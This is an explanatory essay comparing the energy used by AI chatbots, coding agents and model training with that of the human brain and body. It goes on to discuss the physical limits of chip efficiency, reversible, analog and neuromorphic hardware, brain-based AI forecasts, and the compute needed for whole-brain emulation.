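Google researchers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the power used by the machines that run the company's Gemini assistant in everyday service, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling, host computers and idle machines kept ready for busy periods. That is 864 joules, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. The figure drops to 0.10 watt-hours when it includes little besides the busy accelerators. Google also reported that the full figure had fallen 33-fold in a year, so any ratio based on it may soon be out of date.

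Oviedo and colleagues estimated that large models on H100s use a median of 0.31 watt-hours for an answer of about 300 tokens. A person can say the equivalent 150 words in 45 seconds, using 0.25 watt-hours of brain energy, which is nearly the same. The model compares less favourably here than in the chip measurements because this estimate covers bigger models, older chips and the rest of the data centre. But a person who spends five minutes writing 150 words uses 1.7 watt-hours, over five times as much as the model.

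When the median answer is 5,000 tokens long, as with reasoning models, the estimate rises to 3.91 watt-hours. Such requests can account for most of the electricity used even if they are rare. Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled university use in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*. In their model, the most energy-intensive 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity, and multiplying the energy of a typical query by the number of visible prompts understated the total by a factor of 3.4.

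AI agents use far more. An agent calls a language model again and again to plan, run programs, read the results and correct mistakes, and each call includes the conversation so far. Three users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have had their token records converted into energy:

- Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated 41 watt-hours for a median session and 1,300 for a median working day, with two or three agents often running at once.
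- Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, estimated 150 watt-hours per typed prompt and 3 kilowatt-hours per day in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. The range for the daily figure was 1.2 to 5.9.
- Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, studied one engineer's work over ten weeks. They arrived at 0.19 or 4.9 kilowatt-hours per working day, depending on the method.

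The two estimates in the last case differ 25-fold, mainly because they treat re-read text differently. About 95% of the engineer's tokens were earlier text that the system had stored and read again, some 260 tokens for every new one. The lower estimate leaves out this text, while the higher one includes energy for each reading. Vartziotis and colleagues place the higher estimate at or towards the high end of what is plausible. Nobody outside the AI companies has measured the real figure for conversations this long.

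Dividing each amount by 20 or 100 watts shows how long a brain or a whole body could run on the same energy.

| Work | Energy | Brain, 20 watts | Whole body, 100 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Long reasoning query, Oviedo and colleagues | 3.91 Wh | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Median agent session, Couch | 41 Wh | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| Average agent prompt, The Climate Brink | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
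| Day of agents, Vartziotis and colleagues, low | 190 Wh | 9.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Day of agents, The Climate Brink | 3,000 Wh | 150 hours | 30 hours |
| Day of agents, Vartziotis and colleagues, high | 4,900 Wh | 245 hours | 49 hours |

An agent is more efficient than a person if the person would have needed longer than the time in the table for the same work. Hausfather's agents would have to do nearly 19 eight-hour days of work in a day to be more efficient than his brain, and about four to be more efficient than his whole body. The token records don't include how long the work would have taken by hand, so they don't establish which was more efficient. On Hausfather's heaviest day, several agents analysed a large set of geographical data in parallel, which might have taken one person weeks.

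The energy total should also include failed attempts. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) divided the energy used in all attempts by the number of goals achieved. In 41 comparisons, agents used 1.8 to 51 times as much energy per success as a simpler fixed sequence of steps. An agent can therefore waste most of the energy it uses on a job that needs only one or two model calls.

### How much of the person counts

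The choice of which energy use to count matters even more for people than for machines. Suppose an AI agent finishes a report that would take an office worker seven hours. A 2026 white paper from the company Watershed, cited by The Climate Brink, estimates that a job of 5 to 50 calls to a leading model uses 50 to 500 watt-hours.

The worker's brain uses 140 watt-hours in seven hours, and the whole body uses 700. Growing, transporting and cooking food also takes fuel and electricity. The amount varies widely with diet, but if it is five joules for each joule eaten, the whole body's total rises to 4,200 watt-hours.

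Working in an office adds to the energy a person's work uses. *MADP* (2026), a study of automated invoice processing, assumed that offices use 160 kilowatt-hours per square metre each year and that each worker has 10 square metres. Over 220 working days of eight hours, that is 0.9 kilowatt-hours per worker for each hour of work, about nine times what the worker's body uses.

| What counts for the person | Energy for seven hours | If the agent uses 50 Wh | If the agent uses 500 Wh |
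|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 140 Wh | agent 3 times better | brain 4 times better |
| Whole body | 700 Wh | agent 14 times better | agent 1.4 times better |
| Body and food production | 4,200 Wh | agent 84 times better | agent 8 times better |
| Body and office | 7,100 Wh | agent 140 times better | agent 14 times better |

A comparison that includes the energy used by tractors and cookers to feed the person should also include the energy lost in generating the agent's electricity. A power station that burns fuel loses roughly half of the energy as heat. The comparison should also include the energy used by anyone who checks the agent's work. One hour of checking in an office uses about 1 kilowatt-hour, at least twice as much as the agent itself.

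Ratios can become very large when the person's side includes all of their energy use or emissions. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2024) compared carbon emissions rather than energy, and found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page of text than a human writer. It assigned the writer a share of an average person's yearly emissions, based on the time spent writing. In the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, an industrial ecologist criticised the study's method and warned that people could use its headline result to play down the impact of language models.

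The weakness of such ratios is that writers still eat, heat their homes and travel when a machine does the writing. Even the brain's own energy use barely changes with mental effort. Giving one report to an AI agent therefore saves almost no human energy and adds the agent's 50 to 500 watt-hours to the total. Office energy is saved only if the company gives up the space. This added demand is the relevant number for planning electricity supply. The brain-only figure is better for comparing the brain and the AI model as machines, since it leaves out energy that people use for things unrelated to thinking.

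### Training a model and raising a person

At an event in India in February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that people who complain about the energy used to train AI forget how much energy human intelligence takes. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He thinks the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question, and that AI has probably "already caught up" on that measure.

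For short questions, the measurements support Sam Altman's view that AI has probably caught up with people on energy efficiency. He has put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what a brain uses in a minute, and a person needs longer than that to write many answers. That figure dates from June 2025, before agents became common, and the evidence for long jobs is much less clear.

The energy for an upbringing is easy to estimate. A body that uses 100 watts for 25 years takes

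0.1 kilowatts × 25 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 22,000 kilowatt-hours,

or 22 megawatt-hours. Counting only the brain gives 4.4. Olin-Ammentorp uses the whole body, because people gather experience by moving and acting, and calculates that 22 megawatt-hours would train a model with about 10 billion weights.

The largest models take far more energy to train. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview from Epoch AI, training a recent leading model took about 10^26 FLOP. If the chips deliver 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, as Google's Ironwood seems to in practice, one such run uses about 46 gigawatt-hours, equal to 2,100 upbringings. The final training run accounts for less than a quarter of the computing that developers such as OpenAI use for research and development. If all of that computing were counted toward this one model, the total would exceed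 8,000 upbringings.

But a company can copy a trained model, unlike a graduate, as often as it likes. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users. Dividing the 46 gigawatt-hours among them gives 46 watt-hours each, enough to run a brain for a little over two hours. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a message to a free chatbot already includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

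A person's upbringing uses 22 megawatt-hours and serves only one working life. Spread over 40 years of 220 eight-hour days each, that adds about 310 watts during working hours, three times what the body uses. Including learning on both sides therefore gives a large advantage to a widely used model, because its training energy is spread over many more tasks.

There are good reasons to doubt that result. Companies often replace their models and must then train new ones, while a person keeps learning on the job within the brain's usual 20 watts. If few people use a model, the energy used to train it is divided among fewer answers. More fundamentally, parents don't raise children to answer questions, and the children would eat whether or not they later did office work. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that industry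 leaders and sustainability advocates criticized Altman's remarks.

The case for including evolution is that a newborn's brain already has a useful structure, whereas a new model's weights start out as random numbers. Training may therefore have to produce some of the structure that people inherit through evolution, and comparing it with only 25 years of life would be unfair to the model. Olin-Ammentorp also treats evolution as the slowest way humans learn.

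If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years at 100 watts, they used over 50 million times as much energy as the 46-gigawatt-hour training run. But language models learn from text that some of those people wrote, so they depend on that history too. If the energy those people used counts toward a human mind, much of it should count toward the model too. Shared energy also has to be divided in the same way for people and models. Divided among the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the total is about 330 megawatt-hours each, or the energy of 15 upbringings, and future generations will share it too.

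The energy that evolution used is irrelevant to any decision about what to do next, because it doesn't have to be used again. Training a new model or raising a new person still takes energy. Once a model exists, another copy needs only hardware and the electricity to run it.

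## How much more efficient can chips become?

By the best available estimate, ordinary silicon chips could become about 200 times more efficient than they were in 2022 before they reach physical limits, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the recent pace for AI chips, that gain would take about 16 years. Chips would become more efficient than the brain before reaching those limits if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match it, but would only just catch up at the limits if it takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

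### The trend since the 1940s

From the first electronic computers until 2000, the energy efficiency of computing doubled about every 1.6 years, a gain of 54% a year. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, published this trend in 2011. A later article by Koomey and Sam Naffziger in *Electronic Design* magazine put the total gain by 2000 at a factor of more than ten billion. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to 2.6 years, a gain of 31% a year, according to Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*.

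The slowdown happened because manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much as they shrank transistors. Switching a transistor takes about CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the transistor holds per volt. Until about 2000, manufacturers lowered the voltage along with the size, a practice called Dennard scaling. Halving both cut the energy per switch to an eighth. But a transistor designed for a very low voltage never turns fully off, so it leaks current and wastes power. With the voltage nearly fixed, halving the size only halved the energy per switch.

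AI chips have improved somewhat faster than computers in general. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years, or risen 40% a year, and its topic page still gave roughly that rate in late 2026. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the FP16 efficiency of Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPUs rose 55% a year from 2007 to 2025. Part of that came from a one-off, roughly tenfold gain in FP16 speed after Nvidia added FP16 circuits in 2016 and tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one step, in 2017. The same chips' off-chip memory bandwidth per watt rose only 19% a year, so work that depends on fetching weights has improved much more slowly.

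The newest chips keep up with the 40% trend only if shorter number formats count as progress:

| Format | H100 (2022), FLOP per joule | Rubin (2026), FLOP per joule | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 times | 5% |
| FP8 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 2.7 times | 28% |
| Each chip's shortest | 2.8 × 10^12 (FP8) | 1.5 × 10^13 (FP4) | 5.4 times | 52% |

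Rubin's rated efficiency in FP4 is 11 times the H100's in FP16, but the H100 can also run FP8 at twice its FP16 speed, so the gain between their shortest formats is about half as large. Google's Ironwood, from 2025, is more efficient than Rubin in FP16, but only 50% more efficient than the H100. An improvement of 40% a year for three years would have made it 2.7 times as efficient as the H100.

Designers can't keep shortening numbers for long. FP4 numbers have 4 bits, so they can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1, and many models already need longer numbers for some steps. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that these gains will continue.

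### Why vendors report much larger gains

Nvidia advertises far faster progress, but it measures the text a data centre produces per megawatt. It reports a million-fold increase over six generations of its chips. Blackwell Ultra systems produce up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and Nvidia says Rubin produces up to 10 times as many as Blackwell. But peak arithmetic per joule rose only about fourfold from the H100 in FP8 to Blackwell Ultra in FP4.

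Most of the other 13-fold gain comes from using the chips better. A Blackwell Ultra system connects 72 GPUs closely enough to run one large model together. Each GPU stores a small part of the weights, so the system can reply quickly to each user while still using each weight for many users every time it reads it from memory. H100s usually work in groups of eight and need smaller batches to reply as quickly. Batching alone can produce gains this large. For example, serving 64 users at once on an H100 cuts the energy per token 35-fold.

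The result also depends on the model and on how fast each user wants replies. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports a gain of up to 25 times for Blackwell Ultra over Hopper on newer open models, half the figure for the earlier model. A company that sells tokens does benefit from these savings, but they don't measure how fast chips are improving. Once batches are large, making them larger saves little more.

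Little of the speedup in Nvidia's chips has come from better transistors, according to the company's own breakdown. In a 2023 talk, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, described a thousandfold gain in the speed of a single chip over ten years. Nvidia (2023) attributed a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to instructions that do many multiply-and-adds at once, and 2.5 to better manufacturing. These multiply to 500, and skipping zeros accounts for the remaining factor of two. Power per chip also roughly tripled, so the gain per joule was closer to 300-fold. By June 2026, according to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the gain in speed at 5,000-fold over 12 years. Part of that came from putting several chips in one package, which increases power along with speed.

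Better models save energy too. In *Intelligence per watt*, Tunguz cites research by Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues on AI models that run on personal computers. The quality of the models' work per watt rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Better models contributed a 3.1-fold gain and better chips a 1.7-fold gain, or about 30% a year.

### The ceiling for ordinary silicon

Nearly all digital chips use a technology called CMOS, in which pairs of transistors switch wires between a high and a low voltage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how little energy an FP4 operation could take on such a chip if engineers optimised it only for efficiency. They added two costs:

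energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (energy per wire × wires)

A switch has to use more than the Landauer limit to be reliable, so Ho and colleagues allowed 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, about 10 to 350 times the limit at room temperature. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at a time, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. Taking the geometric middle of each range,

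1.7 × 10^-19 joules × 300 switches ≈ 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP.

Each switch also has to charge at least one wire. The energy for this is the wire's capacitance per metre, times its length, times the voltage squared. Capacitance has barely changed since 2007, at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre, and Ho and colleagues allowed for at most a tenfold improvement. They assumed that wires average 12.5 to 190 nanometres, based on how small transistors could become, and that chips run on 0.1 to 0.6 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but complex circuits would then need so much error correction that they would probably save nothing. The middle values give

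6.3 × 10^-11 farads per metre × 4.9 × 10^-8 metres × 0.06 volts² × 300 wires ≈ 5.6 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP.

The two energies are about equal and add up to 1.1 × 10^-16 joules, which corresponds to 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from all the ranges, many thousands of times, and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Their estimate is lower because in many draws one of the energies is far above its middle value and makes up most of the total.

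Leakage adds little to the power use of newer chips. If the 80 billion transistors in an H100 leaked as much as older transistors did, they would waste about 520 watts even when idle. In newer designs, the gate that controls the current surrounds the channel on several sides, and the same number of transistors would leak only about 0.01 watts. Leakage could matter again if engineers lowered the voltage enough.

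The estimate is very uncertain. Its standard deviation is 0.7 powers of ten, or a factor of five, so the model gives roughly a two-in-three chance that the limit is between 9 × 10^14 and 2 × 10^16 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues converted the estimate to FP16 to compare it with the H100. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so an FP16 operation takes about 16 times as much energy as an FP4 one. The FP16 limit is therefore 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency could still improve 50- to 1,000-fold. Rubin achieves little of this gain. By the same conversion, the limit is about 170 times Rubin's peak efficiency in FP16, 150 times in FP8 and 310 times in FP4.

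A working chip would probably fall well short of the limit, because the model covers only the short wires inside the arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from outer memory, while an FP4 operation at the limit would take 0.0002 picojoules. Unless memory also improved, a chip would have to use each weight about 50,000 times per read before arithmetic used more energy than reading the weights.

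### Why engineers at Sandia see less room

Frank and Edwards, researchers linked to the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, gave a much lower figure in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023). They estimated that the basic circuits of conventional chips could become only about ten times more efficient before reaching their limit. The industry's roadmap to 2037 contains only a twofold gain. Lower voltages might multiply that by up to six, for a total gain of 2 to 12 times.

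Much of the disagreement is about what a practical switch includes. Frank and Edwards expect the energy of a typical logic signal to stop falling at about 2 × 10^-16 joules around 2030. Their figure includes the wires and other transistors that each output drives, which multiply the energy of the switching transistors 30 to 40 times. Ho and colleagues assume smaller transistors, shorter wires and lower voltages than the roadmap does. Their middle values come to only 3.6 × 10^-19 joules per switch, including the wire, more than 500 times less than Frank and Edwards's figure. Frank and Edwards think thermal noise will prevent most of these improvements. It disturbs the channel of a single transistor, where they expect the signal to be only about 30 kT by 2028, but the chip must also supply the energy for everything the channel drives.

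Frank and Edwards' figure also leaves out design improvements that reduce the number of switches per operation. They compared the world's fastest supercomputers of 1997 and 2022 and found the later one about 42,000 times more efficient. Better devices and better designs each contributed a factor of about 200. Designers still seem to have room to improve. The H100's transistor count times its clock rate, divided by its FP16 speed, gives 148,000 transistors per operation, while a 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Much of the chip does other jobs, but Ho and colleagues still estimate that it uses roughly ten times more transistors than the multiplication requires.

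The two estimates could therefore both be roughly right. If devices improve tenfold, better design would have to improve efficiency another 20-fold to reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate. At the past rate of 8.4-fold per decade, that would take about 14 years. But some past gains in design came from moving work onto specialised chips, which AI developers have already done.

Forecasts for devices have also tended to be too optimistic. Erik DeBenedictis, another Sandia engineer, told Muehlhauser in *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014) that a logic operation then took about 50,000 kT, including wires, and would take about 2,000 kT by 2030. He expected this 25-fold gain to disappoint people who were used to Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors per chip, and so would expect a 1,000-fold gain. But Frank and Edwards project 2 × 10^-16 joules for 2030, which is still about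 48,000 kT.

### When would chips match the brain?

If efficiency grows by 40% a year, the time needed to close a gap is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(1.4).

If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it is 36 times as energy-efficient as the H100. Chips would close that gap in 10.7 years and achieve a 200-fold gain, the limit for silicon, in 15.7 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, they would match the brain around 2033 and reach the silicon limit around 2038.

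The table starts from Rubin, a more recent chip, and uses both its FP8 peak of 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule and the 1.9 × 10^12 it might deliver in real use.

| FLOP/s to match the brain | Brain's FLOP per joule | Gap at peak | Years from late 2026 | Gap in real use | Years from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | none | already passed | none | already passed |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 7 times | 6 | 26 times | 10 |
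| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 660 times | 19 | 2,600 times | 23 |

Each factor of 100 in the brain estimate moves the date by 14 years. Ordinary silicon may never reach the efficiency in the last row, 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, which is just above the central estimate of the ceiling in FP4 and four times the central estimate in FP8. If the brain's work took 10^18 FLOP/s, as the highest assumptions about firing rates imply, the brain would still be ten times as efficient as ordinary silicon at the FP4 ceiling.

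The time needed to catch up with the brain also depends on the growth rate. If the brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, closing Rubin's FP8 gap would take about 8 years at 28% a year, the rate at which chips have improved in that format since 2022. In FP16, the gap is 29-fold and recent growth is 5% a year, so closing it would take almost 70 years. A forecast of 40% a year therefore assumes that designers will find new sources of improvement to replace the gains from using shorter numbers.

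Whether chips can become much more efficient than the brain depends on which estimate of their limit is right. Frank and Edwards estimate that the energy conventional chips use per 8-bit operation will level off near 29 femtojoules, which is what a brain with 10^15 synapses uses per synaptic event. If one operation did the work of one synaptic event, chips would end up about as efficient as the brain. Ho and colleagues estimate that an FP8 operation could take as little as 0.9 femtojoules, which on the same assumption would make chips more than 30 times as efficient as the brain.

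### Circuits that recover their energy

None of these limits applies to every possible computer. An ordinary circuit wastes energy because it charges each wire suddenly and then drains the charge to ground. In adiabatic switching, the power supply raises the voltage gradually and later draws the charge back. If it takes a time t to charge a capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R, the loss is about

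E = CV² × (RC ÷ t).

Charging and discharging a circuit's wires ten times more slowly wastes a tenth as much energy, until leakage becomes the main loss. The circuit can take the charge back safely only if other signals still record which wires hold it, so it has to use reversible computing.

Frank and Edwards modelled these circuits on future transistors. At low power per unit of area, adiabatic circuits did about 100 times as much switching per watt as the best conventional ones, and 400 times as much at the same voltage. The gain comes from running many slow circuits in parallel, which suits neural networks. But the model doesn't include the extra circuits that reversible logic needs. The designs that Sandia simulated also need a special oscillating power supply that can pass energy to and from the chip with very little loss.

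Working reversible chips save far less energy than the models predict. Vaire Computing, a start-up that develops them, reported in 2025 that its first test chip recovered part of its energy, but the chip saved less than half the energy a conventional circuit would use. DeBenedictis didn't expect reversible computing to be in wide use by 2030, and that forecast seems likely to be correct.

Superconducting logic has produced better measurements. Its switches are Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough). In 2020, Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University described a small processor that combines over 20,000 of these junctions with adiabatic switching. It uses about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per junction per operation, less than the Landauer limit at room temperature. This is possible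 because the limit falls with temperature and the chip runs at 4.2 kelvins. Removing one joule of heat at that temperature takes about 1,000 joules of electricity, which raises the total to about 1.4 × 10^-18 joules. Even with cooling included, the team estimated that the technology would be about 80 times more efficient than conventional chips. However, the processor handles only 4-bit data, and superconducting memory is much less dense than silicon memory, which is a serious problem for AI models with hundreds of billions of weights.

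### Analog and in-memory computing

Engineers can also reduce the number of switches that each operation needs. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, calculate that a modern transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). A digital multiply-and-add involves thousands of switches and uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules. They estimate that a whole system uses 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. This estimate is high for today's best accelerators, since Ironwood seems to use about 1.7 picojoules per FLOP in Google's data centres.

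An analog chip can do a multiply-and-add with very few components. It stores a weight as the conductance of a memory cell (how easily current flows through it) and applies the input as a voltage. The current is the product of the two. When many cells share a wire, their currents add up, so a grid of cells can multiply a table of weights by a list of inputs in one step. The chip also uses the weights where they are stored, as the brain does.

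Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that analog designs could use 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation at the device level. A whole chip would use more, because it has to convert numbers to voltages, and currents back to numbers. Because of noise, high precision also takes a lot of energy, as it does in a synapse.

One of the strongest measured results comes from a speech-recognition chip with 35 million analog memory cells, which Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM built in 2023. It sustained up to 1.24 × 10^13 operations per joule, close to Rubin's FP4 peak, although IBM used a much older manufacturing process. But 35 million cells can hold only a tiny fraction of a large language model, and the chip updates its weights too slowly and imprecisely to train one efficiently.

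### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips save energy mainly by keeping most of their circuits idle until a spike arrives. Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip from 2021, holds up to a million artificial neurons. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in a system called Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts.

Intel reported that Hala Point exceeds 1.5 × 10^13 8-bit operations per joule, about twice Rubin's FP8 peak. In Intel's test, though, engineers had removed nine-tenths of the network's connections, and only about a tenth of its neurons were active at a time, so the figure appears to count many operations that the chips skipped. In a more practical test in 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2 and found that it used about half as much energy as a conventional model on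 a small GPU.

SpiNNaker2, developed by engineers in Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible. Each chip has about 150 small general-purpose processors that researchers can program with any model of a neuron. This makes it useful for experiments, but it uses more energy per spike than a circuit built for a single model, because it has to carry out a program's instructions.

Mamaluy and colleagues point out that these chips use ordinary digital CMOS, so their switches have the same physical limits as a GPU's. Any advantage comes from skipping work and moving less data, so it depends on the task. A network in which few neurons are active can benefit a lot. Training a large model keeps most of the arithmetic units busy, and GPUs and TPUs are still better at that.

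### Forecasts based on brain-equivalent hardware

Several well-known forecasts used the brain's computing power to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, but they were mostly about price rather than energy. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. He expected AI to follow closely, because AI programs had tended to improve as researchers got faster computers.

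The hardware became available roughly when predicted. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number). In an 8-bit format, that is 1.75 × 10^11 operations per second, or about 1.75 × 10^14 for $1,000. By late 2026, AI models could also do much of the work of skilled programmers and mathematicians, though robots still lagged well behind people.

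Kurzweil's hardware forecast did worse. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used a cautious estimate of 10^16 operations per second for the brain and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought nearly 60 times less. If computation per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured since 2023, it would take about ten more years for $1,000 to buy 10^16 operations per second. Yet Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, looks far more plausible in late 2026 than it did to most researchers in 2005.

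A forecast can therefore be wrong about the hardware date by 15 years and still be close on AI, which suggests that the lack of cheap brain-equivalent machines wasn't the main obstacle. Expensive ones existed long before. A supercomputer first reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, and Frontier, the US machine in Frank and Edwards' comparison, reached 1.1 × 10^18 in 2022. Neither machine's speed was enough to produce human-level AI. Running a trained model can also take much less computing than these estimates of the brain imply. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's reply takes about 10^14 FLOP, which a brain equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in a tenth of a second.

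Learning has taken much more. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on the computing needed to train a model instead of the computing needed to run one. Cotra considered several comparisons with biology. The lowest was the brain's total computing over about 30 years of life:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The highest estimate was the computing done by all nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between the lowest and highest, based on how much data a brain-sized neural network might need. The estimates, combined with assumptions about better algorithms, cheaper chips and growing budgets, gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

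Recent leading models took about 10^26 FLOP to train, 100 times the lifetime figure but far below the estimates Cotra weighted most heavily. Training compute was a better basis for forecasts than the price of a computer as powerful as the brain, because developers used their computing power for ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chip efficiency has improved. Most of that growth came from using more chips and running them for longer.

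AI had not transformed the economy on that scale by late 2026, so Cotra's forecast has not been proven wrong, but its median date looks too late. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved the median to about 2040. Models have since become able to do skilled work with less training compute than most of the 2020 estimates seemed to require.

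## What computer would it take to run a human brain emulation?

A moderately detailed emulation of a human brain, running as fast as a living one, would need roughly 20,000 accelerators like Nvidia's H100. Together, those chips would draw about 700,000 times as much power as the brain. The estimate rests on several optimistic assumptions, and a more detailed model could need vastly more chips. The largest simulations so far use much simpler models, and the human-scale ones with published speeds ran 65 to 578 times slower than a real brain.

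### How the level of detail changes the answer

Anyone who builds an emulation has to decide which parts of the brain to represent. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap listed several possible levels of detail, which require enormously different amounts of computing.

| What the model follows | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual spiking neurons and their synapses | 10^18 |
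| Voltages and ion currents in the parts of each neuron (electrophysiology) | 10^22 |
| Distribution of protein complexes inside each cell | 10^30 |

The storage needed varies as widely, from 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The US supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In theory, that is fast enough for the spiking level, but the electrophysiological level would take about 5,700 such machines.

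Even 10^30 FLOP/s would not be enough to simulate every atom in a brain. Chemists simulate the atoms of single ion channels, but usually for billionths of a second or less, and for a few millionths at most. A channel can take thousandths of a second to open or close. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect atomic simulations to supply data for simpler models of neurons rather than to emulate a whole brain.

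Nobody knows which level of detail is sufficient. Researchers could find out by testing models of small animals, whose wiring is easier to map, but the answer might not apply to people. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reports that Israeli and Dutch scientists used computer models to compare neurons across species and found that single human neurons can perform more complex computations than those of other mammals. If so, a neuron model that is good enough for a mouse may be too simple for a human.

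### Two reference models

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed for two models, and much of today's work falls between them in complexity. The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron has a single voltage, which rises with incoming signals, leaks back towards its resting value, and resets after reaching the threshold for a spike. Simulating one neuron this way takes only 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. The synapses have fixed weights, and each signal they pass on rises and then fades.

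Computing the voltages of 86 billion neurons takes at most 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Updating the synapses takes far more. If the brain has 1.7 × 10^14 synapses and the program updates each one 10,000 times per second, even one FLOP per update comes to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking network.

The more complex model divides each neuron into five connected compartments. Each has its own voltage and its own Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the flow of ions, so the model can capture some of the computation in dendrites. Its synapses have a limited supply of transmitter, which spikes use up and which recovers between them. The effect of a spike therefore depends on how recently others arrived. One time step takes about 345 FLOP for a neuron and 8 for a synapse, and there are 10,000 steps in each second:

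neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 10,000 × 345 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 10,000 × 8 = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the synapses account for 98% of it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), an online summary of the same research, rounds this to about 10^19 FLOP/s and puts the memory requirement at 1 to 3 petabytes (1 petabyte is 10^15 bytes). A mouse brain would need only 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes.

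Simulating neurons in more detail would increase the total computation less than proportionately, because synapses account for most of it. A model with 500 compartments per neuron would need 100 times as much computation for neurons but only about three times as much overall.

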